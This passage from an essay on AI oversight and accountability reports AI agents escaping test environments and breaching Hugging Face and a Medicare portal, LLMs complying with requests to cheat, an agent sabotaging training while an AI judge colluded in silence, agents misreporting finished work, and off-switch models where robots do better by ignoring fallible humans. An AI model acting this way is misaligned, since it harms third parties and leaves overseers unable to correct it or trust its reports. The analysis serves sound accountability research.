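So the physicians were excellent at rejecting wrong answers that looked unsupported but poor at rejecting those that cited a source. The source may not have caused the whole difference, since a model can more easily find a source that seems to fit when its mistake is already plausible. Either way, an officer will probably stop the benefits agent from refusing a claim in a garbled letter that cites no rule. She probably won't stop it if the letter cites the right regulation and a real page of the medical file that the agent has misunderstood.

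This also makes it hard for an office to judge its own reviewers. They can report every mistake they caught, but the ones they missed look like correct decisions.

Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

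Deference does little damage when the system is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. Accuracy fell in only 32 of 5,264 observations after they saw the AI's answer, and 12 of these (0.2% of all observations) met a strict definition of adopting a wrong answer from the AI. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so the pathologists adopted a harmful error in about a tenth of those cases. The low overall figure mostly reflects the model's accuracy, so it is weaker evidence of how the same pathologists would do with a worse model.

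### Asking a machine to cheat

People also control an AI system through the instructions they give it, and they may give a machine instructions they would not follow themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the first, 597 people privately observed ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to let a machine report for them and were given different ways to instruct it.

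| Who reported | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine with rules | Specified what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine with training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

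A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half of those who were offered a machine used it, and they were honest at similar rates.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie, so she can profit from the lie and still deny having asked for it.

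Delegation may make people feel less responsible, but these figures measure only what they did. Some participants may have felt fully responsible and enjoyed having an excuse. Others may have avoided thinking about it. The drop to 75% is also puzzling, because someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't deny intending to lie. Köbis and colleagues had not expected the drop. Perhaps even people who have spelled out the lie feel slightly relieved when something else makes the false report.

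In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. Many of the human agents asked for full cheating reported honestly instead, although they would have earned more by complying, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. These are old models, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was to add an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to each user's instructions, which works only if somebody has foreseen that kind of cheating.

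The human agents who refused may be the most important part of the study for the benefits office. A minister who wants to save money might hesitate to order officers to reject valid claims, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. If she could set an AI agent to give more weight to savings, she might never have to hear how it saved the money. Replacing officers with an obedient AI agent can therefore remove a check on their superiors, even if the agent is more accurate when its instructions are honest. The stakes in the experiments were a few cents, and the participants were anonymous. A minister would have less room for denial than they did if her settings were on public record, which is a good reason to publish them.

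### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are higher. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

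The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump told reporters in March that Iran had hit the school, without offering evidence. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that his administration had still not directly accepted blame, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

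The US military also relied on AI in the campaign. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and helped match targets with the units best placed to strike them. Maven used Anthropic's Claude among other models. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven or Claude played any part in selecting the school.

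Press accounts of what went wrong rely largely on unnamed officials, and they disagree. Michigan Public (2026) cited one who said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Several outlets have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's note went unseen and military computer systems failed to share information. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, who think human analysts put the surrounding Revolutionary Guard compound on a target list well before the war and missed signs of a school, which an internet search would have revealed.

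Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He said he did not know exactly how the military had used Claude, but thought its use had followed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he can't know whether the principle was followed without knowing how Claude was used. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

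If Amodei is right that a person made the final decision, it still matters what that person could have known. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally check a target again in the day or two before a strike. But if their information was out of date and they didn't compare new satellite images with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt that the school was a military site, even though they had the authority to remove it from the list.

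If the reports of overreliance on AI are right, reviewers may also have lacked time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review targets at once and much of the work may have been done years earlier. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that reviewers have exceedingly little time to check that a target is legitimate. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Maven programme, has also warned about cutting short human review.

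All of these accounts are compatible with a human making the final decision, so we can't infer much from that about whether anyone controlled the outcome. Having a human decide also hasn't given the families anyone to question, because nine months later no official has publicly explained who approved the target or what that person knew. If officials do explain, they may name the last person to press a button and leave out whoever maintained the database and set the pace of the strikes.

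### When oversight rules make things worse

Governments often respond to worries about AI by requiring human oversight, sometimes by law. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that they can do harm. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as noticing an algorithm's mistakes and knowing when to overrule it. The policies therefore legitimise flawed and controversial systems, because an agency can defend an otherwise indefensible algorithm by pointing to the officer who checks it. The public feels safer than it should, and the agency and the vendor escape blame for the harm.

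The agency's policy therefore makes the officer in Green's argument a moral crumple zone. Green's argument also applies outside government. When a company says that the use of its model was acceptable because a human made the final decision, it assumes that the human's review had some value.

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case and could reject it.

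One reply is that review fails because institutions design it badly, and *AutoAnalysis* offers some support for this. It found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work. Explanations from the AI were also associated with a larger improvement over what people could do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that these findings are exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The findings about explanations are also hard to reconcile with the physicians who trusted wrong answers because a source seemed to support them. Dividing the work looks more promising. An officer who interviews applicants and hears what is missing from their files can contribute more than one who rereads the same file as the agent and mostly agrees with it.

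Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. Unchallenged false assumptions caused civilian deaths long before AI, in his experience, and AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster.

Green could accept most of this, because he objects to assuming that review works. The benefits office could test whether it does by adding files with known mistakes to the officers' ordinary workload, allowing the usual ten minutes for each, and counting how many mistakes they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. Some of the mistaken refusals should cite the right rule and a real page of evidence, since officers are likely to miss those.

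If the officers do badly, anyone who still wants a person to answer for the decisions has to look for someone with more control. The head of appeals can give officers more time or fewer cases, and the minister can stop using the agent. Both have more power over wrongful refusals than the officer who signs the letter, so a tribunal investigating why the mistakes continue should question them first.

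## Responsibility for agents that act without step-by-step supervision

An officer who reviews the benefits agent's refusals has a finished decision to examine. But many AI agents now take long sequences of small steps, such as sending messages and changing records, and nobody looks at most of them. If one of these steps harms someone, the person who started the agent may not have known about the step at the time. That person can still be responsible, but mainly for what they did before starting the agent and what they checked afterwards.

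### Why approving every step doesn't work

In an example by Baum and colleagues, the leader of a research group has a "secretary agent" that sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 an hour and she spends a minute checking each one, checking takes up two-thirds of her working day, and she might as well answer the messages herself.

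In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Someone who spent 30 seconds approving each action would have needed about 147 hours.

The group leader could read a summary at the end of each week instead. Suppose the agent declines meetings when her diary is full or the topic seems minor. Each refusal is reasonable, but by Friday most of the people it has turned away are her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. It has also sent an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had a plausible reason to want it. She can apologise to the students, but she can't get the manuscript back. If the summary gives only the number of declined meetings, she might not even notice that most of them were with students.

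A single step can also be irreversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government security agency, described a man whose AI assistant booked gym classes for him. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the man's explicit approval and could not undo the removal.

### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the group leader should do much of her overseeing before the agent starts. Good managers already set goals and limits for their staff, leave them to do the job, and assess the results. But a new employee also learns from colleagues what matters in the organisation, and her manager can ask whether she has understood. The group leader can't rely on an AI agent to learn her purposes this way, so she has to write them down.

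They call the result a normative agenda, which has four parts. The purposes are what the agent should achieve and which aim comes first if two conflict. The limits of authorisation cover what it may do, with which information and for whom. For example, it may turn down a journalist but may not send unpublished work outside the group. The considerations are reasons to weigh when no rule settles a case, such as her students' dependence on her for supervision. The escalation triggers are conditions under which it must stop and ask her, which might include receiving an unfamiliar kind of request or being about to turn away a third student in a week.

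After the agent has worked for a while, she compares its record with the agenda. She may discover an expectation she had never put into words, such as that students come before journalists. She may also find cases the agenda didn't settle, or learn that a collaborator objects to something the agent did. She then revises the agenda and the agent carries on. Baum and colleagues call this repeated cycle a spiral. Some reviews might happen daily, and others only when her job changes.

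She still has some approvals to make, but far fewer. If the agent handles 320 items a day and 2% of them meet a trigger, she has about six decisions to make and can spend ten minutes on each. ASD (2026) gave similar official advice in July, telling organisations to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, keep logs, and have a way to halt them.

The weak point is that an agent may not recognise a trigger. If it mistakes an unusual request for a routine one, it won't ask about it. Baum and colleagues would therefore place some triggers in separate monitoring software. They also require that changes to the agenda reliably change the agent's behaviour, and that a person can read the records, since written justifications are useless if nobody has time to read them. Baum and colleagues cite a study of working agents in which some reported finishing a task when the system showed they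 hadn't, so the group leader shouldn't rely on the agent's account.

They suspect that current systems don't meet these requirements. If so, they think people should put off using agents for high-risk work that needs this kind of oversight. In the benefits office, where the agent already makes fewer mistakes than the officers, every month of delay would mean more wrongful refusals.

### Answering without being at fault

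Suppose the group leader writes a careful agenda, reads the records and revises the agenda whenever she finds a problem. The agent then reveals a confidential draft in a way that nothing in its record had suggested. She is not at fault, but Baum and colleagues think she still has to answer to the collaborator who wrote the draft. They call this strict moral answerability, a concept that Kiener developed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

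1. A person's role can give her a duty to guard others against certain kinds of harm, as drivers must guard against collisions.
2. Someone who works through an AI agent fulfils this duty by setting, checking and revising its agenda.
3. What she has to answer for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against.
4. So if her agent causes that kind of harm, she has to answer for it, even if she did everything her role required.

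The third step comes from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. The word "strict" also comes from law, where some offences don't require intention, recklessness or negligence.

Shoemaker would object that she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against revealing the draft, because she couldn't have known that the agent was about to reveal it. Kiener replies by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. She had no chance to stop this particular leak, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against leaking a draft.

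This reply seems right, but a lot depends on how broadly we describe the kind of harm, since almost anyone could have taken precautions against "harm" in general and almost no one against this exact sequence of events. Baum and colleagues use the person's role to determine what she must guard against. That works for a group leader, whose duties to students and collaborators are fairly clear. The man with the gym assistant presumably owed some care to a stranger on the waiting list, but it is less clear what role he had towards her.

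The people whose interests the agenda should protect, such as the neglected student and the collaborator, have the right to demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. The group leader can offer a justification or an excuse, or reply that the harm was outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. She can also show them the agenda and what she did to check it, which the head of appeals couldn't do if she accepted responsibility only after the harm was done.

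But this account, like the arguments about responsibility gaps, is about harm, so it may not help an applicant whose appeal the agent correctly refused.

### Four ways oversight can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, which affect who has to answer:

| Failure | How it might happen with the secretary agent | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader never writes down that supervising students matters | The group leader |
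| Translation | She writes it down, but the system can't put it into a form that the agent can use | The company that supplies the system |
| Compliance | The system takes in the instruction correctly, but the agent doesn't follow it | The company that supplies the system |
| Inspection | The record reveals that the agent is turning students away, but nobody notices | The group leader if she didn't read it, or the supplier if she couldn't |

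More than one party may be fully answerable for the same harm. If the supplier's agent ignores an instruction, the group leader still has to answer to her student, and neither party can claim to be only partly answerable. Baum and colleagues think this abundance of responsibility is easier to manage than a responsibility gap, because the remaining problem is whom to ask first. But the office and its supplier could still exhaust a benefits applicant by repeatedly sending her to each other. A sensible rule would require the office to answer her first and pursue the supplier itself.

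The account also changes the role of luck. Suppose two group leaders write equally careful agendas, but only one receives a request that her agenda doesn't cover. Her bad luck is that she failed to anticipate the request, whereas the luck of someone who supervised each step would depend more on what happened at the time. Baum and colleagues don't think this makes her more blameworthy, since she can offer the excuse that she couldn't reasonably have anticipated it. Her bad luck still affects her life, because people rarely demand explanations from someone whose agent has done no harm.

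They also worry about an illusion of control, in which an office produces an impressive agenda, regular inspection reports and a long list of revisions without anyone changing what the agent does. They think their requirements make this easier to recognise, but admit that the requirements don't prevent it. Strict answerability might even make the problem worse. If the public assumes that whoever must answer for the agent is to blame, the person who signed the agenda could become another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

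Baum and colleagues' account covers one person supervising one or more agents. They don't extend it to organisations that act as principals, several people who share oversight, or agents that negotiate with one another. The benefits office is an organisation, so it would have to put someone in a position like the group leader's before the account could apply.

### Consequences that don't reach the agent

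An agent's agenda can forbid a harmful shortcut, but the agent has nothing to lose by taking it. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening an accuracy check, which might hide that the physics is wrong. A scientist could do the same, but she knows that colleagues may find out and that she could lose her standing or her access to the computer, and this may stop her.

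DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry, because only the people and institutions around the agent bear the consequences. Making the agent better at predicting the future doesn't remove the asymmetry. An agent might correctly predict that loosening the check would hide a mistake, and loosen it anyway because its training rewarded finished simulations. Engineers might one day build agents that care about their own future, but DeBardeleben points out that such agents could have a reason to resist shutdown or hide their mistakes.

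How much this matters depends on how much the fear of consequences restrains people. DeBardeleben admits that this pressure is often weak and not always fair. Other things restrain people too, such as the reluctance to cheat that Köbis and colleagues found in many of their human agents. An AI agent that reliably refused to hide mistakes wouldn't need a deterrent. But DeBardeleben worries that a system can learn something other than what its developers intended, and an agent like that has no fear of punishment to restrain it.

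He distinguishes four things that people often run together:

- Alignment makes the model behave better.
- Accountability gives a person a stake in her own decisions.
- Liability gives companies and other organisations a reason to prevent harm and repair it.
- Structural trust comes from the way people set up the agent's work, for example by limiting what it can change and making sure that someone can review and reverse its actions.

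DeBardeleben's main rule for structural trust is that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves it. Adding a second AI model may not be enough. In Anthropic's simulated tests, a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing its work declined to report it because it shared the objection. DeBardeleben would give the reviewer a different task or separate information, and require further approval for sensitive actions.

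#### Whether liability for companies is enough

We hold airlines and manufacturers, not the autopilot itself, responsible for how they build and use an autopilot, and one could argue that we should treat AI agents the same way. DeBardeleben agrees with much of this and doesn't want to move blame from companies to their models. He replies that liability determines who pays after a failure, but something still has to stop the harmful action beforehand.

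A company that expects to pay for all the harm its agents cause will find a way to stop it. Suppose a safeguard costs £300,000 a year and prevents £1 million of harm a year. A company that always has to compensate its victims will buy the safeguard. But if victims can discover and prove only a fifth of the harm, the safeguard saves the company just £200,000 a year, so letting the harm happen is cheaper. Liability therefore works much better when somebody also makes companies report what their agents have done.

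### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it.

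People at OpenAI had known for weeks before the breach that something was wrong. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, compiled a timeline from the company's own disclosures. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and didn't shut it down. Another alert followed on 27 June, and staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI added some protections, and it resumed the tests on 7 July. The breach began three days later. On 29 July, OpenAI found the last of the models involved still running.

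Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face, but several people knew that agents were getting out of the test environment. This was therefore not the kind of unforeseeable harm that Matthias had in mind. In the terms that Baum and colleagues use, it looks like a failure of inspection, because people read the warnings and carried on.

DeBardeleben objects to calling the agents "rogue". On the evidence available when he wrote, they were still pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse it. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report calls the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, which is compatible with DeBardeleben's account. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the report also found that training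 had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. If that made them misaligned, people at OpenAI are still responsible for the training.

OpenAI explained a good deal in the report it published on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decisions in May and June not to stop the agents.

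Researchers whom the company has invited to study one week of events are not a forum in Bovens's sense. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries and have more power to demand answers. Nguyen and colleagues want these inquiries to start with what managers decided instead of why the models behaved as they did. A good first question would be who decided to resume the tests on 7 July, since their timeline doesn't include this.

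### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It gained access to a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. The Australian government says the agent did not access any personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next, using documents that a minister gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell anyone in the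 Australian government, and its security team had known about the incident for the last 29.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he complained to Altman about the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government. He dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the documents do. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them that week.

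Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said of the agent's action, "It wasn't asked to." That may affect how much blame OpenAI deserves, but on the view that Baum and colleagues defend, a principal must still answer for what its agent did. A company that lets agents use the internet should guard against their breaking into other people's systems, whatever it has asked them to do. It is harder to say which person at OpenAI had that duty, and perhaps nobody was watching this run as the group leader watches her secretary agent.

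In other respects, Australia came closer to the kind of accountability that Bovens describes. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament at a committee hearing in October. A later review by the prime minister's department, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticises the government because its procedures were not designed to recognise this kind of incident. The documents about the delay became public because a senator asked for them, so ministers had to answer to parliament too.

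OpenAI has faced questions and judgement in Australia, but so far few formal consequences. Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, including one to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents. It will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Some countries already have such offences for corporate bribery. Under them, a court can convict a company that didn't take proper steps to stop a crime, even if its directors never intended it.

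### What the law secures

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective product injures someone or damages their property, the manufacturer has to compensate them even if it was not at fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by pointing out that an agent learned the harmful behaviour on its own. The manufacturer may have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

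The directive imposes liability without blame, but only for some losses. The benefits applicant who went two months without money would probably get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. She might have a claim if the agent's mistake had caused her a medically recognised psychological injury.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't impose strict liability, since the plaintiff still has to prove her case and the defendant can still argue, for example, that the harm was not foreseeable.

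The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Medicare breach closely fits that description. But a company could pay the damages without identifying the people who let the agent run or explaining why nobody noticed for weeks.

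Reporting rules help with explanation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* adds that OpenAI has signed a voluntary EU code that allows five days for cybersecurity incidents and fifteen for serious harm. Australia is outside the EU, but if a five-day limit had applied from the time OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident, the company would have had to report it by 17 August. Even in Europe, The Next Web points out, the reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

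Article 14 is the part of the AI Act that comes closest to preserving decision authority. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to competent people. The Act counts systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which could last until December 2027 for systems like the benefits agent.

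Baum and colleagues argue that setting an agenda in advance is compatible with Article 14 because the article requires effective oversight, not human approval of every action. Under Article 25, however, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's legal duties. Nobody yet knows whether writing a detailed agenda counts as a substantial modification. If it does, a benefits office might have a reason to give its agent vaguer instructions.

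Article 14 gives the overseer power over the system but doesn't require her to answer to the people affected. Article 86 lets the applicant ask the office for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The office must provide it, but the article doesn't require a person to write it, so the office could have the agent write it too.

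## Whether the two goals come apart as systems grow more capable

If the benefits agent improves every year and the officer who can override it doesn't, her overrides will eventually cause more mistakes than they correct. The office will then have to choose between making more accurate decisions and letting her overrule them.

Some people expect satisfying human preferences and preserving human control to converge. They think nobody can be sure that a system is aligned, or will stay aligned, unless someone can correct it, so people who give up control will sooner or later stop getting what they want. Others expect the goals to diverge as systems become more capable, because they think AI systems will come to judge what is good for people better than people do, and human corrections will then mostly do harm.

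A more cautious position is that the goals diverge only for some kinds of decision, because the value of a person's involvement depends on what information she has that the system lacks, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the decision is properly hers. On this view, a country might let an agent decide routine renewals of an allowance on its own while parliament still sets the amount.

### The off-switch game

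A machine with almost any goal has some reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure whether a certain action would be good for her. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

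If she always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, because she will allow the action if it is good for her and stop it if it is bad, which is what the robot is trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better than the alternatives if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

The result changes if she makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, switching off is worth 0, and she judges wrongly 20% of the time. The expected values are:

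$$\text{acting} = 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

$$\text{waiting} = 0.8 \times 10p - 0.2 \times 10(1-p) = 10p - 2$$

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for her |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 7.5 |

When the robot is 95% sure its action is good, the human has few bad actions to stop, and stopping them gains only 0.4 on average. But she also blocks one good action in five, which loses 1.9 on average. Deferring to her and ignoring her are equally good when the robot is 80% sure, because she is right 80% of the time. In this example, the robot serves her better by ignoring her whenever its confidence is higher than her accuracy.

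Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off. They say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the same conclusion, using a robot that has to estimate the human's preferences from her signals. If she is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

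A designer could deliberately keep the robot uncertain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. They therefore expect that as AI systems make more complex decisions, it will become harder to give them a reason to accept oversight. They also warn that a robot with another way to learn what the human wants might disable its off switch, find out, and only then decide what to do.

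### When the machine knows more

A robot can also have a reason to bypass a human who never reasons badly, if it has information that she lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that is helping someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. Neither can see what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely:

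| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant consults her only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst old code can do is fail harmlessly. This policy is worth 1.75, although she makes no mistake under either one.

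Garber and colleagues prove that an AI system never needs to defer to a person who knows nothing relevant that the system doesn't also know. This condition plausibly holds for many decisions in which a very capable system has more data than its overseer and more time to analyse it. But the same proof implies that if the system can tell the overseer everything it has observed, she can make the decision just as well alone, assuming she reasons perfectly.

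Real overseers can't absorb everything, and partial improvements in information or communication can reduce their role. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving a person more information, or letting her and the assistant exchange a limited amount, leads the best-performing assistant to consult her less. An office that gives its officers better summaries may well get better decisions, but it can't assume the officers will play a larger part in making them.

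### Obedience and its limits

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants and acts on its best estimate. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, the second robot satisfies those preferences better. The worse her orders are, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, though the robot takes longer to learn what she wants. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they best serve her preferences.

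That proof assumes the robot correctly models the kinds of thing she might care about. Suppose the benefits agent's model of the head of appeals includes accuracy, speed and cost, but not whether applicants are too ill to reply to letters. She orders it to give people in hospital another month. If no weighting of accuracy, speed and cost would make this the best option, the agent will treat her order as a mistake and ignore it, however many times she repeats it.

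In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of what the person cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient, and eventually still did better than robots that simply obeyed. The researchers therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

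They also suggest a test. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and calculates how many it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. With one of their methods of estimating preferences, a robot with a good model should nearly always follow a first order. If the robot would have disobeyed many of them, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

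Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in a robot's model of human values can remove its reason to let people switch it off, which is when people most need the switch. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on fewer assumptions, such as engineers having built one small module correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward function can satisfy all five of the standard criteria for a correctable agent. Designers who want a system to accept correction even when it is confident probably have to require this separately, rather than expect it to follow from the aim of good results.

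### A veto in the benefits office

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how the same officers can help with one agent and do harm with another. Suppose officers review all the agent's decisions and can reverse any of them. The agent's error rate is *e*, the officers catch a share *c* of its errors, and they wrongly reverse a share *f* of its correct decisions. Then

$$\text{final error rate} = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

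Say the officers catch half the errors and wrongly reverse 2% of the correct decisions. For every 1,000 appeals:

| | Agent wrong 10% of the time | Agent wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's mistakes | 100 | 10 |
| Mistakes the officers correct | 50 | 5 |
| Correct decisions they reverse | 18 | about 20 |
| Mistakes that remain | 68 | about 25 |

The officers are equally skilled in both columns. With the worse agent, they cut the error rate from 10% to 6.8%. With the better one, they raise it from 1% to about 2.5%. The veto reduces errors only if the agent's error rate *e* is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 3.8% here.

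The office could keep the veto and tell the officers to use it less. If they still caught half of the better agent's errors, they could reverse at most about 5 of its 990 correct decisions without making its record worse. They might manage this by reopening a case only when the applicant brings new evidence. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against reviewing every decision than against keeping the veto.

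It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals and the officers can only turn refusals into payments. With the better agent, the officers correctly approve 5 valid claims and wrongly approve about 20 invalid ones. Anyone who thinks wrongly refusing a sick person is more than about four times as bad as wrongly paying someone should still want the veto. This fits the view that the goals diverge only in some decisions, since the same veto would do more harm than good where both kinds of mistake are similarly harmful.

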